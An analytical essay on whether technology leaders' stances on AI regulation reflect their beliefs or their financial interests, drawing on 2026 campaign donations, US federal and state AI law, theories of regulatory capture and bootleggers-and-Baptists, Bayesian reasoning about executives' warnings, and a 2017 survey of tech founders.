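# Ideas or Material Interests: What Explains Technology Leaders' Positions on AI Regulation

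## The question, the people and the rules in dispute

Since about 2015, the people who found, run and finance artificial intelligence companies have argued publicly over whether and how governments should regulate their products. Some have asked for rules, others have fought them, and a few have done both within a year. Some observers think these leaders take positions that serve their financial interests, whatever reasons they give. Others think they act on their beliefs about AI, markets and government, and would take much the same positions with less at stake.

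Neither ideas nor material interests neatly explain the political donations made around the US midterm elections of November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell nearly the same product, access to a large language model, often to the same customers. Yet money from the two companies went to opposing political groups. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the money in AI politics, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the same network. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind a rival network. According to Gage, donors to Leading the Future believe that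 regulation entrenches established firms and helps China, and that a single federal law should replace state laws. The Public First side believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its developers need binding rules now.

The split between the two firms could reflect belief, since firms in the same trade should want the same rules if money decides. It could also reflect material interest, because a firm that has built its name on safety may lose less from strict rules than its rivals do, and could profit from them. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, treats the two camps as one. It adds up more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors, and describes the total as one small industry buying influence over its own regulation. The same donations therefore serve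 as evidence for both accounts.

### Who the leaders are, and whom they speak for

Some of the technology leaders in this dispute are founders and chief executives of companies that develop AI models, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI. Others head the large platform and chip companies, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models. The rest are venture investors like Andreessen and Horowitz, who own stakes in many young firms.

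A technology leader's views can differ from what the company lobbies for. The Brockmans' $25 million is a gift from two people and does not establish OpenAI's position as a company. Shareholders are one source of the difference. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the company's position can hardly differ from his for long, whereas Huang owns only a few percent of Nvidia. Anthropic is about to become more answerable to outside shareholders. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, with $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. People who buy those shares will care about that loss, and they need not have any view about catastrophic risk.

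Employees also exert influence, and not always in the direction their company's leaders favor. Gage lists employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as the people behind Dream NYC, a group allied with the Public First network, so money from inside OpenAI went to both sides. Companies also act through trade associations, whose letters reflect what their many members could agree on. A company can let its association oppose a bill whose aims the company's own chief executive has praised, without anyone having to lie.

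### Interests, ideas, positions and preferences

A material interest is what a person or firm stands to gain or lose in money, market share, legal liability or control. For example, a restaurant owner has a material interest in her town's proposal for stricter kitchen inspections if her new kitchen would pass and the cheaper restaurant across the street would fail.

Ideas are beliefs, either causal or principled. Causal beliefs are about how the world works, such as a restaurant owner's belief that inspections prevent food poisoning. Principled beliefs are about what is right, such as the belief that diners deserve a clean kitchen whatever it costs. In the AI debate, "advanced models could escape human control" is a causal belief, and "the state should not decide what people may build" is a principled one.

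Her position is what she says or does for or against the rule. Everyone at the council meeting can hear her speak in favor of it, but nobody can observe her motive. She may want her competitor gone, fear for the diners, or both, and the speech would sound the same whichever it was.

A stated preference is what someone says they want, as when a restaurant owner tells the local paper that she would like an inspection every month. A revealed preference is what someone's choices suggest they want. Her statement is more credible if she paid a private inspector for years before any rule required it, and less credible if she quietly asked a councillor to exempt restaurants of her size. Choices need interpreting too, since her insurer may have offered a discount for the private inspections.

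### Six kinds of rule

Whether a given executive is "for regulation" has no single answer, because the word covers rules that put their costs on different people.

Licensing is the most intrusive of the rules in dispute. A developer must get the government's permission before it releases a model, and the government can refuse. The United States has no general licensing requirement for AI. The closest measure is an executive order that, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, asks some companies to give the federal government 30 days to review their frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release. Companies can decline this request.

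Safety disclosure rules let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to disclose how they assess its safety. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* explains that California's rules, which took effect in January 2026, require developers of advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Complying takes little extra work for a company that already publishes such assessments, but a newcomer has to build the process from scratch.

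Liability rules apply after harm has occurred and determine who pays when a model injures someone or helps a user do so. Executives dislike liability largely because its cost is hard to predict. It is coherent to favor liability as a substitute for licensing, or to accept disclosure rules in the hope of gaining protection from lawsuits.

Export controls and copyright divide people along other lines. Export controls bar the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, chiefly China. They cost Nvidia sales but help American model developers by slowing Chinese competitors, so a developer's chief executive can consistently back strict controls and oppose every domestic safety rule. The copyright dispute is over whether developers must get permission, or pay, to train models on books, articles and pictures. Companies that disagree about catastrophic risk could all face these costs.

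Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. People who want no regulation can support it, as can people who want one strict national standard. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty separate regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. This is an argument for a single regime, whether strict or lenient. Little can therefore be inferred from support for "a national framework" without knowing what the framework contains.

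The wording also determines how much state law survives. A draft called the Great American AI Act would have preempted some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The preemption clause, quoted in The Daily Signal, covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but not laws on what happens once the model is in use. On its face, the clause would have stopped a state from telling a laboratory how to test a model in training, but not from penalizing a company for what its chatbot tells children.

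### Federal law as of December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed one enacted law in August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes.

Congress has not preempted state AI laws, though Republican leaders and the White House have tried more than once. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget package, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Distribution Strategy Group, *Congress Still Has No AI Law*, 2026). By November Republicans were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). The White House wanted it in the annual defense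 bill, which passed without it.

President Trump then acted by executive order. Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "burdensome" ones by March 11, according to The Next Web (2026). It also threatens states with the loss of federal funds, which the senators who want to repeal it object to in the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that only preemption by Congress could fully stop the growth of state laws, and that the Commerce Department missed its deadline. But the threat had some effect, as Virginia's lawmakers held back on AI bills this year for fear of losing broadband money. Other states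 kept legislating, and by March 2026, 44 states had at least one AI law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, is the closest thing to a federal safety law. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The sponsors revised their June draft over seven weeks of comments and narrowed its preemption clause, according to the press release on Capitol Releases. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for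 AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Klaassen and Klonick expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast that change and consider a federal standard possible.

### The main disputes, 2015 to 2026

- July 2015: AI researchers, joined by Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called in an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- July 2017: Musk urged US state governors to regulate AI before a disaster forced them to, and Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible.
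- June 2018: Google, after protests by its staff, said it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage.
- June 2020: IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft halted sales of the technology to US police.
- April 2021: The European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and regulates the riskier ones more heavily.
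- October 2022: The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- March 2023: Musk and many researchers signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months.
- May 2023: Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing powerful models.
- October 2023: President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.
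- December 2023: The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force, with duties that begin in stages.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety and liability bill for the largest models.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- July 2025: The Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget package.
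- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: Trump signed the order against state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on preemption, liability, copyright and child safety and asked for a law by the end of the year, as the law firm Proskauer reported.
- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.
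- August 2026: Colorado's attorney general proposed rules to carry out that state's AI Act, according to Proskauer.
- September 2026: Industry leaders issued a run of grim warnings about AI, and Congress left for the campaign without legislating on them.
- November 2026: Democrats won the House and the Senate, which Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reads as new power to investigate and legislate.
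- December 2026: Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, and Democrats turned to the wider harms of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

### Why the motive matters

Legislators use what executives tell them as evidence. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that the September warnings gave some members a new sense of urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that the laboratories "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act at once. Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI burn money, rather than safety.

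An executive's motives affect how much a listener can learn from a warning about AI. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If an executive would sound the alarm 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it is not, the alarm multiplies the odds by four, and the listener should raise the estimate to about 31 percent. But suppose the alarm benefits the executive either way, because it advertises a powerful product or excuses a slowdown that the company's finances had already forced. The executive will then sound it 80 percent of the time in both cases, and the listener should stay at 10 percent. The estimate should not fall, because a warning that is equally likely whether or not the danger is real is no evidence for or against it. The same reasoning applies to an executive who would lose money under a rule and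 says that the danger is small.

Johnson's reply includes a test of motive: leaders who mean what they say can slow down on their own. The test is weaker than it looks, since a company that slows alone may lose its customers to one that does not, so a sincere believer might want a law binding everyone. Much of the public no longer tries to tell sincere leaders from insincere ones. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 74 percent of Americans said they do not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails. Distrusting everything these leaders say means losing useful information, because they see unreleased models months before any regulator does.

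## What interest-based and idea-based explanations predict

A listener can learn from an executive's warning or reassurance only by knowing how a self-interested leader would behave differently from a sincere one. Economists and political scientists have argued over this since the 1970s. They were writing about truckers, oil refiners and pension schemes, but their theories also apply to AI, and so do the weaknesses that critics have found in them.

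### Regulation that an industry wants

The economist Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", contrary to the common assumption that governments impose it on unwilling industries. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

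Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would usually rather restrict entry than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms and the old ones must then share it. His example was the quota system for oil imports, which cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but only if they could have stopped new refineries from claiming a share. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each loses too little to investigate, while the companies stand to gain enough to supply political parties with money and votes.

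Stigler checked the theory against the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. If economic interests shaped the limits, states would allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete well, and where the roads could bear the weight. The limits followed this pattern, and these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also studied which occupations obtain licensing laws, but conceded that those results were "not robust". Fifty years after the article appeared, an essayist in ProMarket complained above all that Stigler "overclaims". Readers now associate the article with regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George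 J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) gives the politician a larger role. In its model, a regulator sets a price to maximize political support. A higher price raises the industry's profits and wins its support, but loses support among consumers. Cutting the price slightly below the monopoly level barely reduces the industry's profit but still benefits consumers, so the regulator always sets the price below that level. Industries therefore get only part of what they want, and a rule can serve both an industry and the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman has since made a similar point about drug approval, whose costs large firms bear more easily than small innovators do, and about the Dodd-Frank financial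 reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. So even if an AI rule were proven to improve safety, its corporate supporters could still be acting out of self-interest.

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations and hoped to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in removing them. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain this. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because people who cannot buy a legal drink may buy an illegal one.

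Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that the details of a law often reveal who the bootleggers are. They will back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal, which pleased the producers of dirty coal as well as most environmental groups. Yandle has also applied the label to AI regulation, in an article that appears on Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page. Bootleggers and Baptists are easy to tell apart by occupation, but an AI executive can play both parts, warning of catastrophe while selling a product that a safety rule would protect from competition.

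### When a costly rule pays

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $30 million a year, regardless of size. Each start-up earns $40 million a year in revenue and has $25 million in other costs, so the rule turns its $15 million profit into a $15 million loss and drives it out of business. The established company, or incumbent, picks up half the revenue of each start-up that closes. If one closes, the incumbent gains $20 million in revenue but pays $30 million to comply, leaving it $10 million worse off. If ten close, it gains $200 million and ends up $170 million better off. An interest-based explanation therefore predicts that the incumbent will oppose the rule if it expects one start-up to close and support it if it expects ten to close.

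In general, the rule benefits the incumbent when

n × s × R × m > C

where n is the number of competitors that close, R is the revenue of each, s is the share of that revenue that passes to the incumbent, m is the fraction of it that the incumbent keeps as profit, and C is the incumbent's own cost of compliance. The example sets m at 1, which is reasonable only if extra customers cost almost nothing to serve. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that large AI models come close to this, because training is expensive and running a trained model is cheap by comparison. If the incumbent kept only half of the captured revenue as profit, it would need four closures to gain instead of two.

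Differences in compliance costs can put direct competitors on opposite sides of a rule. A company that already publishes its risk assessments might face new costs of only $5 million, so a single closure would leave it $15 million ahead. The developer with the best safety practices may therefore have the strongest material interest in a safety rule. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had a similar advantage in the early 1990s, when the government restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl. In Yandle's account, the company gave up logging on 320,000 acres, while the restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal land to all loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit rose 81 percent to $86.6 million.

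How many firms close depends on how lawmakers write the rule. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover only the largest developers. A rule that exempts start-ups drives none of them out, so an incumbent that supports it pays to comply without facing less competition. Such support counts against the entry-barrier explanation, though not decisively, because exemptions may not last. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover a much wider range of models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

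One objection is that large technology companies have had this incentive for decades and rarely acted on it. They have mostly lobbied against new rules on privacy, liability and competition, including privacy rules that small rivals would have found harder to meet. In 2021 Zuckerberg did propose to Congress that online platforms should need adequate systems for detecting illegal content before they could claim immunity from lawsuits over what users post, but he suggested that the standard could vary with a platform's size.

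Stigler's own list of the limits on political favors helps explain this reluctance. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the first oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 percent. Official procedures are also slow and expensive, and they give outsiders a say in how the industry operates. Frontier developers may also need legal barriers less than truckers did. Vipra and Korinek find that scarce computing power, data and talent already keep competitors out of the market for the most capable models, and $30 million adds little to the cost of entering it. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that frontier developers want rules to shut out start-ups at the frontier, but weaker where a rule would burden companies that build smaller models or give their models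 away.

A more general criticism of interest-based theories is that they can explain any outcome. Stigler held that his theory also accounts for the exceptional rules that harm an industry, and Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "They are everywhere". Someone gains from almost every law, so finding a beneficiary afterwards proves little. An AI company could be said to oppose a rule to save money, support it to burden rivals, or keep quiet to avoid offending the government. Jacobsen, a political scientist who reviewed research on ideas in economic policy, attributed the revival of that research to discontent with interest-based models, which needed auxiliary assumptions to explain particular decisions. The theories avoid this problem only when researchers work out who gains from a rule before looking at who supports it, as Stigler did with truck weight limits.

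### Beliefs about what one's interests are

The incumbent in the example knew how many start-ups would close and how much of their revenue it would capture. Real executives have to guess, based on their beliefs about technology, markets and government. In *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane classified such beliefs as causal beliefs, principled beliefs and worldviews. Worldviews are broad assumptions about what exists and what is possible, and religions are the clearest example. The conviction that machines can surpass human minds works in much the same way in AI, since someone who rejects it will find most arguments about catastrophic risk pointless.

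Goldstein and Keohane accepted that people pursue their interests, but argued that ideas serve as road maps when people are unsure how to get what they want, help them settle on one of several acceptable outcomes, and continue to influence policy once institutions embody them. Two executives with identical shareholdings could therefore disagree over licensing because one expects it to prevent a disaster and the other expects it to delay useful products. Stephen Krasner, a contributor to the same volume, doubted that ideas came first and thought rulers invoked the idea of sovereignty when it suited their more mundane interests.

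Mark Blyth gave ideas a larger role in *Great Transformations* (2002), a study of economic policy in the United States and Sweden. The depression of the 1930s and the inflation of the 1970s left businesses, unions and officials unsure what had gone wrong. Blyth argued that people in this situation need a theory of the crisis before they have definite interests to pursue, because their circumstances alone do not show them which policy would help. An AI developer may face the same difficulty in deciding whether to support a licensing agency, since it does not know what its models will be able to do in three years or who will run the agency.

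Companies can also learn what they want by dealing with governments. In *Firm Interests* (2008), Cornelia Woll examined telecommunications companies and airlines in the United States and Europe. Some former monopolies went from asking for protection to calling for open global markets within a decade. Woll concluded that material circumstances alone did not explain the change, and that contact with officials had shaped what the companies wanted as well as how they asked for it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that changes its position when a new administration arrives may have changed its view of its interests.

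Rodrik (2014), in *When Ideas Trump Interests*, argued that to act on self-interest, people need ideas about who they are and what they are trying to maximize, how the world works, and which actions are open to them. An autocrat who wants revenue will tax heavily if he thinks his subjects have to pay, and lightly if he thinks they can evade the tax, so his desire for revenue alone does not determine the rate. Rodrik also asked why people cite the public interest if doing so is only a cover for their own interests. Presumably it persuades some people, in which case ideas affect policy even when the speaker does not believe them. Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, developed a framework in which ideas and vested interests influence each other. If they are right, a leader's position will seldom have a single cause.

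Idea-based explanations can be as empty as interest-based ones. If the only evidence that an investor believes in free markets is that he opposed a safety bill, the belief does not explain his opposition. Blyth's argument has a related weakness. Every decision involves some uncertainty, so a researcher could apply the argument to any of them. Jacobs (2011) warns in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, a guide to testing such explanations, that studies of crises may overstate how much ideas matter in ordinary times.

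Jacobs wants evidence that an idea existed before the decision and had a prominent source outside it. An explanation without such evidence is hardly credible, but one with it may still be wrong, since people can choose whichever available idea serves their interests. He also wants researchers to specify when they expect believers to change their minds. A single change of view can refute the claim that a leader's beliefs are rigid. Woll's claim that leaders learn is harder to refute, because almost any reversal can be described as learning unless there is independent evidence of what they learned and from whom.

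### Support for the lesser evil

A leader may also support a rule that goes against both their interests and their beliefs, because a worse one might pass without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weak federal law would cost a company $10 million a year and a strict one $60 million, and that passing the weak law would rule out the strict one. If the company thinks the strict law otherwise has a 30 percent chance of passing, its expected cost without the weak law is $18 million a year, so it should support the weak law. At 10 percent, the expected cost is $6 million, so it should oppose the weak law. The company should switch to support once the chance passes one in six, although it would still prefer no law.

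Historians of the welfare state have faced this problem. Paster, in the *Introduction* to a book on employers and social policy, describes scholars who argue that employers often backed laws protecting workers because they expected gains in productivity and profit. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, objected that scholars had often misjudged what employers wanted, and had inferred influence just because the outcome matched employers' apparent preferences. Some prominent executives cooperated with the Social Security Act of 1935, but they did so during the Depression, when some kind of law was likely, so their cooperation does not establish that they would have preferred it to no law. David Broockman (2012) took up this "problem of preferences" in a study of business support for Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people.

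If a company supports a bill only to avoid a rule it likes less, its support should fade when the threat of that rule fades, and it should meanwhile try to weaken the bill. Support for a federal AI law that would preempt stricter state laws is an obvious candidate for this explanation. The explanation would fit poorly if the company kept asking for the federal law after the state laws had failed, or without a preemption clause. Strategic support is the easiest explanation to abuse, because a critic can apply it to any inconvenient act of support.

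### Why one statement fits every account

Suppose a chief executive tells Congress that AI needs sensible federal rules. Stigler might see an attempt to keep out competitors, and Yandle a company using others' moral arguments to support rules it would profit from. Goldstein and Keohane might see a sincere belief about risk, and Woll a company that is still working out what it wants. Hacker and Pierson might suspect that the executive is trying to head off stricter state laws. The statement is about equally likely on all of these accounts, so it does little to distinguish them.

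Jacobs gives reasons to expect public statements to make ideas look more important than they are. People in politics have an incentive to hide selfish motives and present their choices as good policy, even in their memoirs. They may also come to believe what they say. Someone who has to defend a policy feels uncomfortable doubting it, and tends to relieve the discomfort by finding the arguments for it more persuasive. Experiments have similarly found that people drift toward beliefs that benefit them. Someone persuaded this way would, even in a candid interview years later, describe a sincere belief that did not cause the original choice.

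Selection makes it even harder to separate ideas from interests. Jacobs observes that conservative districts tend to elect sincerely conservative representatives, who have both personal convictions and career reasons for casting the same votes. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund founders whose views suit them. Beliefs can also create interests. If Anthropic would lose less than its rivals from strict safety rules, one reason may be that its founders' beliefs led them to build a company that could operate under such rules.

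Bayes' rule, by which a listener can weigh an executive's warning about AI, works for motives too. Let "belief" stand for the hypothesis that a leader acts mainly on beliefs about AI, and "money" for the hypothesis that the leader acts mainly on material interests. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if belief) ÷ P(evidence if money)

Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be acting on belief or on money. The leader then publicly calls for regulation, which has a probability of 0.8 if the leader acts on belief and 0.7 if the leader acts on money. Because the call is only about 1.14 times as likely from a leader who acts on belief, the observer's probability that the leader does so rises from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the leader instead does something costly, such as giving up a profitable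 contract over safety, with probability 0.4 if acting on belief and 0.05 if acting on money. That action is eight times as likely from a leader who acts on belief, so the observer's probability rises from 50 to 89 percent.

That result depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a self-interested leader would give up the contract. If doing so also brought admiring press coverage and attracted good engineers, that probability might be 0.2. The odds that the leader is sincere would then only double, raising the probability from 50 to 67 percent. The absence of a costly act is weaker evidence, because most sincere leaders would not perform one either. With the original figures, it lowers the probability from 50 to 39 percent. Repeating a statement adds little evidence, because a company's communications staff can produce ten public calls for regulation as easily as one. Ten calls would nearly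 quadruple the odds if each were independent of the others.

### Four tests

Nobody can measure how likely a leader's conduct would be under each explanation, but an observer can ask whether it would be ordinary under one and surprising under the other. Four questions help: when the leader took the position, whether it hurts the leader's material interests, whether it fits the leader's positions on other issues, and whether firms with similar interests take different positions.

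Timing matters because a motive has to exist before the position it explains. A belief is a more convincing explanation if the leader expressed it before owning shares in an AI company. A change of position looks self-interested if it follows a change in the business without new evidence about AI. Jacobs cites Goldstein's finding that Congress and presidents kept cutting American tariffs after the Second World War even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. If material conditions had driven policy, it would have turned protectionist sooner. The test can mislead, since a founder may adopt a view because they expect investors or regulators to reward it soon.

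The sacrifice involved in taking a position should be measured after subtracting its benefits. Jacobs describes Alastair Iain Johnston's study of China's more cooperative approach to arms control, which could have reflected new ideas about security or a wish for a better image. Johnston found that China mostly joined agreements that put few limits on its military and rejected those that would have imposed real constraints. An AI company that endorses only the rules it already meets has likewise given up little. Spending a large sum is not necessarily a sacrifice either. A company may expect to earn back what it spends on lobbying, and a $25 million donation may matter less to a billionaire than a lost contract does to a small firm.

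Consistency is a useful test because most beliefs apply to more than one law. Someone who opposes safety rules because they think government should not direct technology ought to be uneasy about export controls and public subsidies for AI too. If the principle appears only where it saves money, interest is the better explanation. Another test is whether a proposal's details fit the reason given for it. Jacobs gives the example of President George W. Bush, who defended his 2001 tax cuts partly as a stimulus for a slowing economy, though most of the cuts came later and went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend the money. Similarly, a leader who calls for a federal law because AI could be catastrophic should care about its audits and penalties at least as much as its preemption clause. Some apparent inconsistencies are reasonable, since a person can believe both that China is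 a military threat and that a domestic safety agency would do its job badly.

If material interests determine leaders' positions, firms with similar interests should take similar positions. OpenAI and Anthropic are an imperfect pair for this test, given Anthropic's reputation for safety, and Jacobs warns that there are usually more material differences than a researcher can rule out. People who change employers, such as Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, allow a closer comparison because their material interests change more than they do. A view that stays the same after such a move is more likely to be a conviction than one that changes with the employer. However, beliefs can also cause the move, since people sometimes leave a company because they already disagree with it.

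## Surveys and experiments on what technology founders believe

Executives who testify before Congress have reason to tailor their answers to the legislators, customers and investors who are listening. They have much less reason to do so when they answer a survey whose researchers publish only averages. Researchers can also ask about industries in which the respondent owns nothing, such as floristry or oil. A founder who opposes regulation only when it costs them money should care less about the rules in those industries.

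### The 2017 survey of founders

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, ran what was then the largest political survey of technology founders. They expected people in the same industry to share predispositions, meaning values that last through adulthood and shape views on many policies. These values might draw people to the industry, help them succeed there, or develop through their work. The rival explanation was that founders, like other rich people, support policies that make them richer.

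The researchers drew a random sample of 8,499 founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. They tested questions on some of them and registered their predictions in advance. In the last week of February 2017 they sent the final survey to 4,245 others, of whom 691 (16 percent) answered. The analysis covers the 603 who were US citizens or residents. Most were millionaires, and they most commonly ran companies with up to about 100 employees. Founders whose companies had closed are underrepresented, probably because their email addresses no longer worked.

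That same week the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors, many of them in the top 1 percent by amount given, and 1,636 members of the public. Only 4.4 percent of the public sample, about 72 people, called themselves millionaires, so comparisons between founders and other wealthy Americans are rough. In March 2018 the researchers asked Stanford undergraduates majoring in computer science or biology the same questions.

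Founders were largely Democrats and liberal on most subjects. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 percent had supported Donald Trump. Nearly all (96 percent) favored same-sex marriage, 87 percent supported free trade agreements, and 56 percent wanted more immigration. Most also said they would accept higher taxes. Higher taxes on incomes above $1 million had 83 percent support, and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes.

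The founders' views on regulation resembled those of Republicans. About 82 percent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers. Good Authority's *America's tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017) puts the share among ordinary Democrats at about 30 percent. Seventy-four percent of founders wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 33 percent of ordinary Democrats and 18 percent of Democratic donors. Seventy percent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. On a scale from 0 to 1 combining such answers, founders scored 0.15 points more conservative than Republicans in the public and within 0.05 points of Republican donors.

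The researchers asked members of each group which of four statements came closest to their views. Founders were the only adult group in which a majority wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programs but not to regulate business tightly. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each statement.

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute, don't regulate | Regulate, don't redistribute | Neither |
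|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18 | 60 | 3 | 19 |
| Democratic donors | 63 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Republican donors | 3 | 21 | 2 | 75 |
| Democrats in the public | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Republicans in the public | 29 | 35 | 9 | 27 |
| Millionaires in the public | 32 | 30 | 9 | 29 |

Only 24 percent of founders agreed that they would like a government that does nothing beyond defense and policing, compared with 44 percent of Democrats in the public. This doesn't fit Silicon Valley's libertarian reputation.

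### Uber, florists and undergraduates

Financial self-interest alone does not easily explain why founders would support taxes on themselves and also want it to be easier to fire workers, though they could still hold the second view for financial reasons. The researchers therefore looked for questions that involved the same principle but in which founders had no financial stake.

Half the respondents in each group were asked whether Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, was fair. Among founders, 93 percent called it fair, compared with 43 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans in the public. The other half judged florists who raise prices on a holiday. (*The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand 2020) quotes Malhotra describing the holiday as Valentine's Day or Mother's Day.) Among founders, 96 percent called the florists' prices fair, which suggests they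 were not just defending a technology company. About six in ten Democrats and Republicans called the florists' prices unfair.

This is good evidence that founders hold a general view about prices, but weaker evidence about their views on regulation, because a person can think a price is fair and still want the government to inspect the car.

Another experiment asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 4, their agreement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. For some respondents, the researchers replaced "business" with the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. Founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points when the statement was about technology. But agreement also rose among people with no technology company to protect, by 0.46 points among Democratic donors and 0.19 among ordinary Democrats. The differences between founders and the other groups were not statistically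 significant.

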